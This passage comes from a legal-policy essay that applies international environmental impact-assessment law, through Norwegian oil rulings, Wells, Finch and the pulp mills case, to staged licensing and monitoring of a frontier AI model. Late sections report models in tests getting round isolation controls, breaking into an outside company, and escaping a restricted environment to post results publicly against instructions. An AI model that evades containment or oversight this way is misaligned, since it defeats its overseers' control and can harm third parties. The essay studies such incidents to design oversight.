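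The court then required States to have an "adequate, timely and comprehensive" impact assessment, made in good faith and based on the best available science, before authorizing a potentially dangerous activity. For petroleum, the assessment must at least estimate the emissions, including those from burning the fuel abroad. The authorities must also consider whether the project is compatible with their climate obligations and consult the public while all options are still open.

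Norway's process up to 2016 did not meet this standard, and the judges agreed with the groups that it had not been fully comprehensive. They nevertheless found no violation, because Norway could still fill the gap before approving any production plan. Their reasons amount to a set of conditions for postponing an assessment:

- The law requires a further authorization, and holding an earlier licence does not entitle a company to expect it.
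- The authorities can refuse that authorization, and must do so if the project would breach the State's basic obligations.
- The later assessment is comprehensive and up to date, and it considers effects abroad and the combined effects of several projects.
- Officials do not excuse projects from it so often that it loses its purpose.
- The authorities consult the public before they decide.
- People whom the project may affect learn enough, early enough, to challenge the authorization in court.

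The Norwegian majority's reasoning suggests one more condition, that the early step must do little harm by itself. The European judges did not state this condition, but postponement would make little sense without it, because a later assessment of the production plan could not have undone a disaster during exploration.

The ruling is a limited guide to cross-border harm. Article 8 protects people within a State's own jurisdiction, so it does not give a neighbouring country's residents a right to an assessment. The court also leaves States a wide choice of means in climate policy. A court applying the no-harm rule might be stricter, particularly where the harm could be sudden.

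### A power to refuse that officials seldom use

Several organizations warned the European Court of Human Rights that Norway's last step worked much less well than the law suggested. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions pointed out that the ministry had ever refused only two production plans. Norway had 88 active fields at the end of 2020. The two environmental groups called approval a foregone conclusion, because by then a company has paid for exploration and the State expects the revenue.

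The network also reported that, since the Supreme Court's ruling in December 2020, the ministry had excused as many projects from submitting a production plan as it had approved. A field can obtain an exemption from the impact assessment if it produces no more than 4,000 barrels of oil a day and officials expect no other significant effects. Ten fields could each produce 3,900 barrels a day, or 39,000 in total, and their climate effects might never appear in any assessment.

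Other objections concerned timing. ClientEarth argued that a project assessment only reacts to a plan a company has already made, and that the company pays for the study and may tilt it towards approval. The Norwegian Grandparents' Climate Campaign accepted that any early forecast of emissions would be uncertain, but argued that even an uncertain one would help the country decide whether to extract oil from the area at all, a question that officials reviewing a single field will not reopen.

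The judges agreed that widespread exemptions could defeat the purpose of the assessment. In reply to the point about small projects, they said that EU law forbids authorities to ignore combined emissions. They did not answer the point about the two refusals, and relied instead on the ministry's legal power to refuse and its promise that it would in future assess the burning of oil and gas. They also relied on a recent opinion of the EFTA Court, which interprets EU market law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, that national courts must undo the unlawful consequences of a missing assessment.

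This is the weakest part of the judgment. A low number of refusals does not prove that refusal is impossible, because companies may drop or improve poor plans before they apply. But a State that asks others to accept a postponed assessment should be able to show that its officials sometimes refuse permission or impose conditions that change a project, because neighbouring States have little reason to wait if those powers are never used in practice.

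### What happened at Norway's last step

Three oil developments in the North Sea soon tested the court's confidence. The ministry approved a production plan for the Breidablikk field in June 2021, and plans for Tyrving and Yggdrasil in June 2023. None of the impact assessments covered the effects of burning the oil and gas. For Breidablikk, the ministry relied on studies from 2013. The government had argued in court that these effects should be assessed at the last step, but it then approved all three plans at that step without properly assessing them.

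The law firm Schjødt's newsletter *Norwegian court invalidates PDO approvals over climate assessment* reports that an appeal court ruled against the ministry in November 2025. The court gave the ministry six months to reconsider the approvals but did not stop work on the fields. In May 2026 the government decided not to revoke the approvals, according to the trade site Inspenet.

On 13 November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, under the EU directive on impact assessment, the State must assess the emissions from burning the oil and gas a project will produce, and describe their effect on global warming, before it approves the production plan (Høyesterett's own summary, *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig*, 2026). By six votes to five, the judges added that the assessment must consider those emissions together with the emissions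 from other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf.

Norway's top court invalidated the approvals of three offshore oilfields, but production continued. *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Three Offshore Oilfield Approvals* (Offshore Engineer, 2026) reports that the oil companies were not parties to the case, so their permits did not automatically lapse. Two of the fields were already producing, and the largest was due to start in 2027. The ministry has to examine the approvals again, and the energy minister promised to follow the court's requirements (Drugmand, 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*).

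Observers disagree about how much the ruling will change. The law professor Christina Voigt told Tveitdal (2026), in *Jussprofessor*, that it was now completely open whether the State would approve new fields. *Energy minister can still develop Norway's oil and gas industry* (2026), from Norway's News in English, describes a smaller effect, in which the government only has to make sure that further fields fit its emissions policy.

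The outcome partly supports the European judges, because Norwegian courts enforced the last step. But the final ruling came more than three years after the groups sued and more than five years after the ministry approved Breidablikk, and by then the field was in production. An oil field releases its emissions over decades, so even a late ruling can prevent some of the damage. If a court annulled the approval of an open-weight model even five weeks after its release, it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

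### What a State can identify at the start

EU law has a stricter rule on consent given in several steps. It comes from the *Wells* case (European Court of Justice, 2004), which concerned a British quarry that had a mining permission from 1947 but had been dormant for years. In the 1990s the authorities set new conditions so that work could resume, without considering an impact assessment. Delena Wells, who lived nearby, objected. The court held that setting the conditions was a new consent, so the authorities had to assess the mining if it was likely to have significant effects.

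The judges distinguished a principal decision from an implementing decision, which must stay within the limits set by the principal decision. In the passage that Landmark Chambers' *R (Delena Wells) v The Secretary of State for Transport* quotes, they held that the State must identify and assess a project's effects when it takes the principal decision. An effect may wait for the implementing decision only if nobody could identify it earlier, an exception that Estates Gazette also records in its case summary.

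In the Norwegian case, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether a later step could make up for a gap in the assessment, whereas under *Wells* the State must first show that it had a reason to leave the gap. In 2013 the amount of oil under the Barents Sea was unknown, but the effect of burning oil on the climate was well known. On the reasoning in *Wells*, Norway could have left the exact figure for later, but not the whole subject of climate effects. Webster's dissent reached much the same result. However, the opening of a sea area falls under a separate EU directive on plans and programmes.

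For AI, the *Wells* rule is the more useful of the two because it separates what a State can learn in April from what it cannot. Before pretraining, State A can identify the danger that someone will steal the weights, or that the new model will be better than the last one at breaking into computer networks. It may leave for later the findings it cannot yet make, such as that the model completes an attack on a company's network in 30 percent of attempts, or that the model behaves badly when it has access to the company's systems.

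Under the rule, State A must also decide what it is approving. If it approves the training and the sale together, the April assessment must cover every effect of the sale that State A can already identify. If it approves only the training, the sale is a separate principal decision and needs a full assessment in November. State A would be at fault if in April it declared the sale too distant to study, and then in November treated it as a detail of a project it had already approved.

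### How far ahead an early assessment must look

Even a broad assessment needs a limit on which effects it covers. For example, Company A's model may help a customer write software that a third person misuses in another country three years later. Two supreme courts recently set that limit differently in cases about oil.

#### The well in Surrey

In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a plan to extract oil in southern England for about twenty years. The developer's assessment counted only the roughly 140,000 tonnes of emissions at the site, although burning the oil would release more than 10 million tonnes. The court held, by three votes to two, that the council acted unlawfully by granting permission without an assessment of the emissions from burning the oil.

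Everyone in the case agreed that people would inevitably burn the oil. Estimating the emissions was also simple, because the assessor only had to multiply the quantity of oil by a standard figure. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, contrasted this with a factory that makes steel. Manufacturers may turn the steel into many different things, so any estimate at the outset of what those products will emit would be guesswork. The two dissenting judges thought that the burning was too remote from the well, and that a local council was the wrong body to deal with national climate policy.

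#### The railway in Utah

The U.S. Supreme Court set a much tighter limit in *Seven County*, where it treated the oil drilling and refining that a railway might encourage as separate projects. The majority stressed that the agency approving the railway had no power over those projects, which other authorities regulated. It also said that a project's own effects still count if they appear later or further away, as when polluted water runs off a site into a river. Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They thought the agency could not lawfully have refused the railway over what others would do with the oil, so studying the matter would have served no purpose.

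#### Where a training run fits

| Feature | Well in *Finch* | Railway in *Seven County* | Company A's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| How certain the next step is | Burning is inevitable | Drilling is likely but depends on others | Use is almost certain, but serious misuse is not |
| Who takes it | Refiners and consumers | Oil companies | Company A trains further, uses and releases the model; strangers misuse it |
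| Whether anyone can estimate the effects | Yes, by simple multiplication | Only roughly | Only as a range |
| Who can control the later steps | Other authorities and consumers | Other authorities | State A, until publication of the weights |

Until release, the training run is more like the oil well. Company A trains the model to use and sell it, just as the developer drilled to sell oil for burning. The company itself plans the further training, internal use and release, and State A can regulate each of these steps, so the American reasoning about separate projects does not fit them.

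Misuse by strangers is harder to classify. A general-purpose model resembles Lord Leggatt's steel because people put it to thousands of uses, most of them harmless. It also resembles the railway because the harm depends on other people's choices. But an oil company needs permits, so the American judges could assume that another authority would examine the drilling. An attacker does not apply for a permit, so if State A leaves misuse out of its assessment, no later official will examine it.

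The narrower American reason, that the railway agency had only the powers Congress had given it, does not help State A either. International law treats a State as a whole, so State A cannot reply that its technology regulator had no authority over misuse. State A can give the regulator that authority or ask another ministry to act.

The estimate need not be exact. Suppose again that 100 of Company A's 100 million users want help with a serious attack. Two will get it if the safeguards stop 98 percent of them, and fifty will if the safeguards stop only half. In April, State A cannot say which figure is right. But a range of two to fifty is enough to justify planning tests of the safeguards, and the tests in October can narrow it. This is close to Webster's suggestion of using a few scenarios, and it requires far less than forecasting each attack.

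International law offers some support for looking this far. The European Court of Human Rights extended the logic of *Finch* to the still earlier step of exploration, before any well produces oil. It also referred to the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change, which calls for climate assessments of industrial projects that may affect other States. According to the European Court, the International Court of Justice also considered it reasonable to expect such assessments to cover possible downstream effects. But that opinion concerns emissions that certainly contribute to warming, so a court could accept this reasoning for oil and still hesitate over a harm that depends on a criminal's actions.

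### Whether any State has a suitable later step

State A may leave matters for later only if the project will have to stop at a later point while officials examine them. Existing AI laws mostly don't require this. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must report to the AI Office by the time of the sale but may sell without the Office's approval. The California and New York laws require reports but don't make developers wait for an answer.

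Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. But sales go ahead until the Commission acts, and a recall order achieves little once the model's weights are public. Under Norway's law, by contrast, no oil company may start production until the ministry has approved it.

China comes closest to requiring approval. A provider whose public AI service can influence opinion must file it with the authorities. Companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so in practice it works much like a licence that can be delayed or refused. The national regulator had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025. But officials review only services for the public in China, and they mainly check the content of the answers.

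The United States briefly adopted a different kind of licence. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required permission to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The government abandoned it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download, so it would have controlled a private transfer to one foreign company but not publication worldwide. Still, it shows that a government can define a licence for moving weights across a border.

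None of these laws includes a step, before the developer acts, at which officials must consider serious harm to other countries and may refuse permission. Amodei proposes risk assessments that would let the government block training or internal use. This would create two such steps, but no State has adopted the proposal. At present, a government that approves or tolerates a training run after a limited assessment is relying on a later decision that its law does not provide for.

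#### The money comes at a different point

Oil and AI also differ in when companies spend money, which affects whether officials can realistically refuse approval. Unless the ministry consents, Norwegian law forbids a company to sign major contracts or start building before the ministry has approved its production plan. The last approval therefore comes after exploration but before most of the spending. The Norwegian majority relied on this rule when it rejected the argument that refusal was unrealistic.

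Company A has spent $417 million on pretraining before anyone considers the sale. In terms of spending, the start of pretraining most resembles approval of an oil production plan, and the release is more like opening the taps on a finished platform. But testing the finished model shows how dangerous it is, much as exploration shows how much oil there is, so in terms of knowledge the release is closer to approval of the plan.

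A State can reduce the pressure without changing when it decides. It could tell Company A in writing before April that permission to train gives no right to release. It could forbid the company to sign customer contracts for the new model or announce a release date before the release assessment. These restrictions would not recover the cost of training, but they would keep the company from adding to what it stands to lose. Officials could also make more use of partial approvals, such as access for vetted customers only, which a company will fight less hard than a ban on release.

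### A staged scheme for Company A

Suppose State A passes a law that requires its permission before any internal use, sale or publication. The state could then divide the assessment as follows.

| Before | State A assesses | What may wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in April | Security of the weights, the training data, the planned later training, and a range of harms from use and release | Measured abilities and the strength of safeguards |
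| Internal use, in September | What the finished model can do, how it behaves, and which systems it can reach | Misuse by customers |
| Sale of access, in November | Whether customers can get round the safeguards, and how fast the company can block them | The effect of removing the safeguards altogether |
| Publication of the weights | The most that a capable attacker could get out of the model when nobody can recall it | Nothing that only State A could prevent |

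The April assessment is broad, but it must fully cover anything that could go wrong during pretraining, such as theft, because a later study would come too late to help. This follows from the condition that the early step must do little harm by itself. Oil exploration met that condition easily, but a training run meets it only if the weights are well guarded and the unfinished model cannot reach outside systems. If State A cannot satisfy itself on both points, assessing the rest later is not enough.

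Reinforcement learning has no row because the April assessment covers whatever training the company has planned. If tests in July reveal far more risk than anyone assessed, State A cannot wait until the September assessment to address it.

Each assessment should also record what it leaves out, who will study the omitted effects, and which decision must wait for the results. Norway's ministry did none of this properly in 2013. It referred climate effects to its work on management plans, but no company needed a management plan before it could drill. For Company A, a sufficient entry in April might read: "Safeguards against misuse have not been assessed. The regulator will test them in October, and no sale may begin before it has decided." Other States could then check in October whether the test had taken place.

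#### Telling other States in good time

Assessing in stages helps with notification. A government that first wrote to other States in October about a sale in November could not give them, before the sale, the six months to respond that the International Law Commission's articles allow. If State A describes both the training and the planned sale in April, the other States have seven months before customers get access. State A would need to send test results later, once it has them, but the other States could already say which of their systems are most exposed or ask for particular tests.

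The early notice could delay Company A. If the April assessment finds a significant risk from pretraining itself, State A would have to postpone its decision on pretraining under the same articles while it waits for replies. A company that wants to start in April should therefore submit its plan well before then.

#### Counting several models together

The narrow majority in Norway required officials to add a new field's emissions to those of the fields they had already approved. It is less obvious how to add up the effects of AI models. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each new field makes the total worse, but a second model with the same abilities as one already in circulation may add very little, as people who favour open models point out.

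Other effects do accumulate. If five companies in State A each train a model and each has a 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 10 percent, assuming the risks are independent. An assessor who looked at each company alone would miss this combined risk. State A should therefore assess the models together where the number of developers drives the risk, as with theft, and compare them with each other when assessing what a new release adds.

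#### If the later steps do not exist

The scheme depends on the law that State A has passed. Without it, State A could not make Company A wait at any point after April, and a thin April assessment would be the only one that could affect the project. State A would then have to assess the release along with the training in April, and assume that the safeguards might fail and that the company might publish the weights unless it had bound itself not to. Much of that assessment would be guesswork about a model that had not yet been trained. A State can avoid this by passing such a law before November.

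## Monitoring after the assessment, and what it cannot replace

Even if State A assesses every step of Company A's project beforehand, some dangers will appear only once people use the model. In the pulp mills case, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to assess includes "continuous monitoring" of a project's effects once operations have started and, where necessary, throughout the project's life. Applying the river treaty, it told Uruguay to keep monitoring the Botnia mill and to ensure the company followed Uruguay's own rules and the river commission's standards.

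### A duty to go on assessing

Judge Christopher Weeramantry had already argued in 1997 that an impact assessment does not end when the project begins. He wrote this in a separate opinion to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a system of dams on the Danube that the two sides had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build. He reasoned that nobody can foresee every danger of a complex project, so the assessment of any sizeable project must continue for as long as it operates, and larger projects need more monitoring. He found a precedent in the *Trail Smelter* case, where the tribunal ordered the Canadian smelter to install observation stations and sulphur dioxide recorders and to report regularly.

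Weeramantry also held that assessors must judge an old project by present-day standards. A scheme begun under a 1950 treaty and still running in 2000 would have to meet the standards of 2000. The judgment itself sets a milder rule, that States must give proper weight to new standards when they continue activities begun in the past. For AI, taking account of new standards could matter as much as the duty to keep measuring, because methods of testing models improve quickly. State A could not defend a model in 2028 merely by showing that it had passed the tests of 2026.

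Weeramantry's separate opinion is not binding, and it relies partly on two articles of the Danube treaty. But he also claimed that, under environmental law, any treaty likely to affect the environment significantly would include a duty of monitoring, even if the treaty does not mention one.

In the San Juan road judgment, the International Court of Justice said its 2010 pulp mills judgment had held that the duty to carry out an impact assessment "is a continuous one". But the 2010 judgment itself words this differently, requiring an assessment beforehand and monitoring afterwards. The difference could be important because monitoring only measures what a project does, while an assessment also considers what the project may do next and whether it should be changed. If the duty to assess continues, a State that receives alarming measurements has to evaluate the risk again.

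The restatement probably adds less than its wording suggests. The Court presented it as existing law, then decided the case on the other half of the rule, under which Costa Rica's later studies could not make up for the missing assessment. It did not explain what would trigger a fresh assessment. However, the Court objected that those studies looked only at past damage, which favours the stronger reading. By that reasoning, a State that only collects measurements is arguably not continuing its assessment.

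### One bad reading at the Botnia mill

On 9 January 2008, two months after the mill opened, its waste water contained 13 milligrams per litre of AOX, a class of chlorine compounds that can include long-lasting pollutants. The limit was 6, a figure that Uruguay's environment ministry had taken from the impact assessment and made binding on the company. The International Court of Justice still found no breach, because it saw no convincing evidence that the reading was more than an isolated episode.

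The mill's permit also allowed the company to average its readings over a year. If the company had taken one reading a week and the other 51 had all been 3 milligrams, the year's average would have been about 3.2, well under the limit.

Argentina could at least point to a numerical limit that the mill had exceeded. In the road case, nobody had set a maximum for sediment in the San Juan, and the Court refused to treat every measurable increase as significant harm.

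A limit is of little use without a baseline, a record of conditions before the project. Uruguay said its environmental agency had tested the river for 15 months before the mill opened, on top of almost 15 years of more general monitoring through the river commission. The early records helped Uruguay because phosphorus in the river, though above Uruguay's own standard, had been high before the mill existed. The mill added only about 15 of the 19,000 tonnes that entered the river each year. Nicaragua had no such record for the San Juan. Costa Rica replied that Nicaragua could still have compared the water upstream and downstream of the road works, which it had not done.

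To monitor the mill, scientists from two Argentine universities sampled the river at ten sites, Uruguay's agency at sixteen and Botnia at four, and Uruguay's water company tested the drinking-water intake. Argentina complained that Uruguay had far better access to the facts. This did not persuade the Court, partly because Argentina had produced so much data itself.

### What to measure in an AI model

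A State that fears harm from a foreign AI model cannot take its own samples, as Argentina could from its bank of the river. Only Company A holds the records of what its model did in training and what customers have asked it to do. Argentina's complaint about access would be much stronger here, so State A has more reason to make sure that somebody outside the company can check the records.

| | Botnia mill | Company A's model in training | Company A's model in use |
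|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | River water before the mill opened | What the previous model could do, and how often it broke its restrictions | What attackers already achieve without the model |
| Limit | 6 milligrams of AOX per litre | A success rate in test attacks, and no unauthorized contact with outside systems | The share of dangerous requests that get past the safeguards |
| Who measures | The company, two Uruguayan bodies and Argentine scientists | The company, with checks by a public authority | The same, with reports from victims and outside researchers |

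The baseline for a model in use is the hardest to obtain. If attacks on hospitals were already rising before November, a further rise in December proves little about Company A's model, just as high phosphorus proved little about the mill. State A would have to start collecting figures on attacks before the sale begins and, where possible, find out which attackers used the model.

Yearly averages suit a pollutant that does its damage slowly, but not the theft of a model's weights, because a single theft may do all the damage. State A could average minor failures, such as mildly harmful answers that slip past a filter, but the limit should be zero for theft or for a model's escape onto outside systems. The Court's demand for evidence of an enduring problem would make little sense for such events.

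### When operations begin

Uruguay authorized the mill to operate on 8 November 2007, and it started the next day. It is less clear when a model starts operating. It could be at the first step of pretraining, or only when somebody gives it real work.

The ordinary meaning of "operations" suggests that they start when a model is first used, since training a model is more like building a mill than running one. On that reading, the 2010 judgment would not require any monitoring while Company A trains its model from April to August. The Court's 2015 summary of the rule leaves out the phrase about operations having started and mentions only the life of the project. That wording suits a road, because soil washes into the river during construction, but a summary is weak authority for changing the rule.

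Monitoring exists to catch harmful effects, so it should begin when the activity could first have them. During pretraining, this mainly means watching for intruders, because the unfinished model is not yet carrying out tasks. During reinforcement learning and tests, the model does carry out tasks and can sometimes reach other computers, so it could cause harm whether or not it has customers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face during internal tests had got round controls meant to isolate them, although nobody had told them to attack that company.

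OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring meant to let staff intervene before an incident escalates, and the company's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among its methods. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also varies its safeguards by stage. It keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests and closely monitors them in internal use, and guards against large-scale misuse once outsiders have access. These are a company's accounts of its own conduct, but they make it hard for a State to argue that monitoring during training is impractical.

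The question of when operations begin does not arise under European law, because the duty of continuous assessment starts with the large pretraining run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer whose planned training falls short of the AI Act's threshold should still track its computation during and after training, in case the total crosses the threshold.

### Reporting incidents

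Routine monitoring is good at finding gradual change, but AI laws rely on developers to report sudden events. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Code of Practice adds deadlines that run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

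California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline.

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. If someone steals Company A's weights in May, the theft itself is a reportable breach under the Code. Under SB 53, a theft counts only if it results in death or injury, so the report might come a year later or never. SB 53 does cover one kind of incident before anyone is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring or control. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

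A developer can therefore learn a good deal about its model that no law obliges it to report. OpenAI has started to disclose some of this voluntarily. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The company chooses what to include, which limits how far another government could rely on these disclosures.

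None of these laws routinely sends the reports to other countries. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles would require State A to pass the information on. Under Article 12, the States concerned exchange information about the risk while the activity continues, and under Article 17 the State of origin must notify others of an emergency without delay and by the fastest means available. The articles are not a treaty, but a State that knew of the theft in May and did not tell the others would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care.

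### When an unchanged model turns out to be more dangerous

A pulp mill that nobody alters keeps producing much the same waste. But even if an AI model's weights don't change after the assessment, testers can discover something new about it, or outsiders can find ways to draw more capability from it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes behaviour that monitoring revealed after the tests before deployment had missed it. The company had let some of its staff use a model trained to work alone for long periods, and had monitored what it did. The model often kept looking for ways round restrictions that had stopped earlier models. On one task, it was told to share a result only within the company, but after about an hour it found a way out of its restricted environment and posted the result publicly. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from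 the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks that followed.

Here, while few people had access, monitoring found a danger that testing had missed. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, expects this to happen regularly, because laboratory tests cannot reproduce everything that people do with a model. Sheahan proposes having other models search users' responses for signs of failure. Still, OpenAI uses monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each method has limitations.

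Assessment beforehand is still needed even if monitoring catches what it misses. Monitoring worked in this case because OpenAI had already decided to limit access, record what the model did and keep the means of stopping it. Someone has to check those arrangements before the model starts work. Monitoring was also too slow to prevent the leak. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was harmless, a better way to train a small language model, but OpenAI could not have recalled instructions for making a pathogen either.

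#### More computing power and better tools

A model's useful ability can also rise without further training. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested models on simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to attack completely. When models could process 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million, performance improved by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker would need more money to use the extra tokens, but no extra skill.

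Tools can make an even larger difference. In 2024, security researchers at Google gave existing models a debugger and similar aids, and allowed up to 20 attempts at each problem. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the best score rose from 5 to 100 percent. An assessor who had relied on the first figure would have judged the models almost useless for exploiting such flaws. Developers now often test models with such tools from the start, so jumps of that size should be rarer, but they still cannot test a model with tools that are invented later.

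Even simple repetition helps an attacker. If Company A's model completes a network attack in 30 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### When a finding should reopen the assessment

The rule on major changes covers only part of this, because it concerns changes to the activity. If Company A gives its model a web browser, or lets each customer use ten times as much computing power, State A can treat that as a major change. But if a stranger invents a better tool, Company A's activity has not changed, so any duty to reassess it must come from the continuing duty to monitor and assess.

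Customary law has no test for when that duty requires a new assessment. A sensible test is whether the finding contradicts something on which the earlier decision depended. Suppose State A allowed the November sale on the understanding that the model would complete a network attack in at most 45 percent of attempts. In February, a new tool raises the rate from 30 to 60 percent. State A should reassess, and in the meantime it can have the company restrict the tool or cap the computing power each customer may use. If the tool raised the rate only to 35 percent, State A would just need to note this in the file.

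This test also addresses the complaint that developers would face endless reassessment. People constantly publish new ways to get past safeguards, but most of these will not invalidate any important assumption, provided the first assessment recorded its assumptions and left some margin for error.

EU practice is similar. A developer that has convinced the European Commission that its large model poses no systemic risk must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially, or if the information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. The Code of Practice also includes access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use among the reasons to update a model's risk report. For a company's most capable models on the market, it normally requires an update every six months in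 any case.

Sometimes the limit itself needs to change. The International Court of Justice said that the two governments should start a review of the river commission's standards if they proved inadequate for a stretch of water such as the one beside the mill. By analogy, if attackers did serious damage with a model that stayed within State A's 45 percent limit, State A would have to reconsider the limit.

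### Copies that nobody can watch

Once Company A publishes the weights, the model runs on computers that neither the company nor State A can monitor. No one holds a record of the requests, so no one can measure how often the model gives dangerous help. The company also cannot interrupt a task or cap anyone's computing power.

State A still has some sources of information. It can retest its own copy of the weights whenever a new technique appears, examine altered versions that people post in public model libraries, and collect reports from victims. California's reporting system, for example, accepts incident reports from the public as well as from developers. State A may therefore learn early that a new tool has doubled the model's success rate. It can then warn other governments and help hospitals strengthen their defences, which may prevent a good deal of harm, but it cannot withdraw the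 model.

The assessment before publication must therefore allow for improvements that have not happened yet. For example, an attacker might spend $100 on computing per attempt, and the model might complete, on average, 10 of the 20 steps in an attack, with each tenfold increase in computing adding four steps. If the price of running the model falls to a tenth every year, the model will complete 14 steps for the same $100 after one year and 18 after two. Testers who spend only $100 per attempt will miss this improvement, but they can measure it before anyone uploads the weights by spending $1,000 and then $10,000 per attempt.

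Future tools are harder to allow for than future prices. State A can add a margin for them, though any figure will be partly a guess. It can also require Company A to sell access for some months before publishing the model, and watch what customers do with it. If their tools raise the success rate from 30 to 60 percent, State A will find out while it can still refuse publication.
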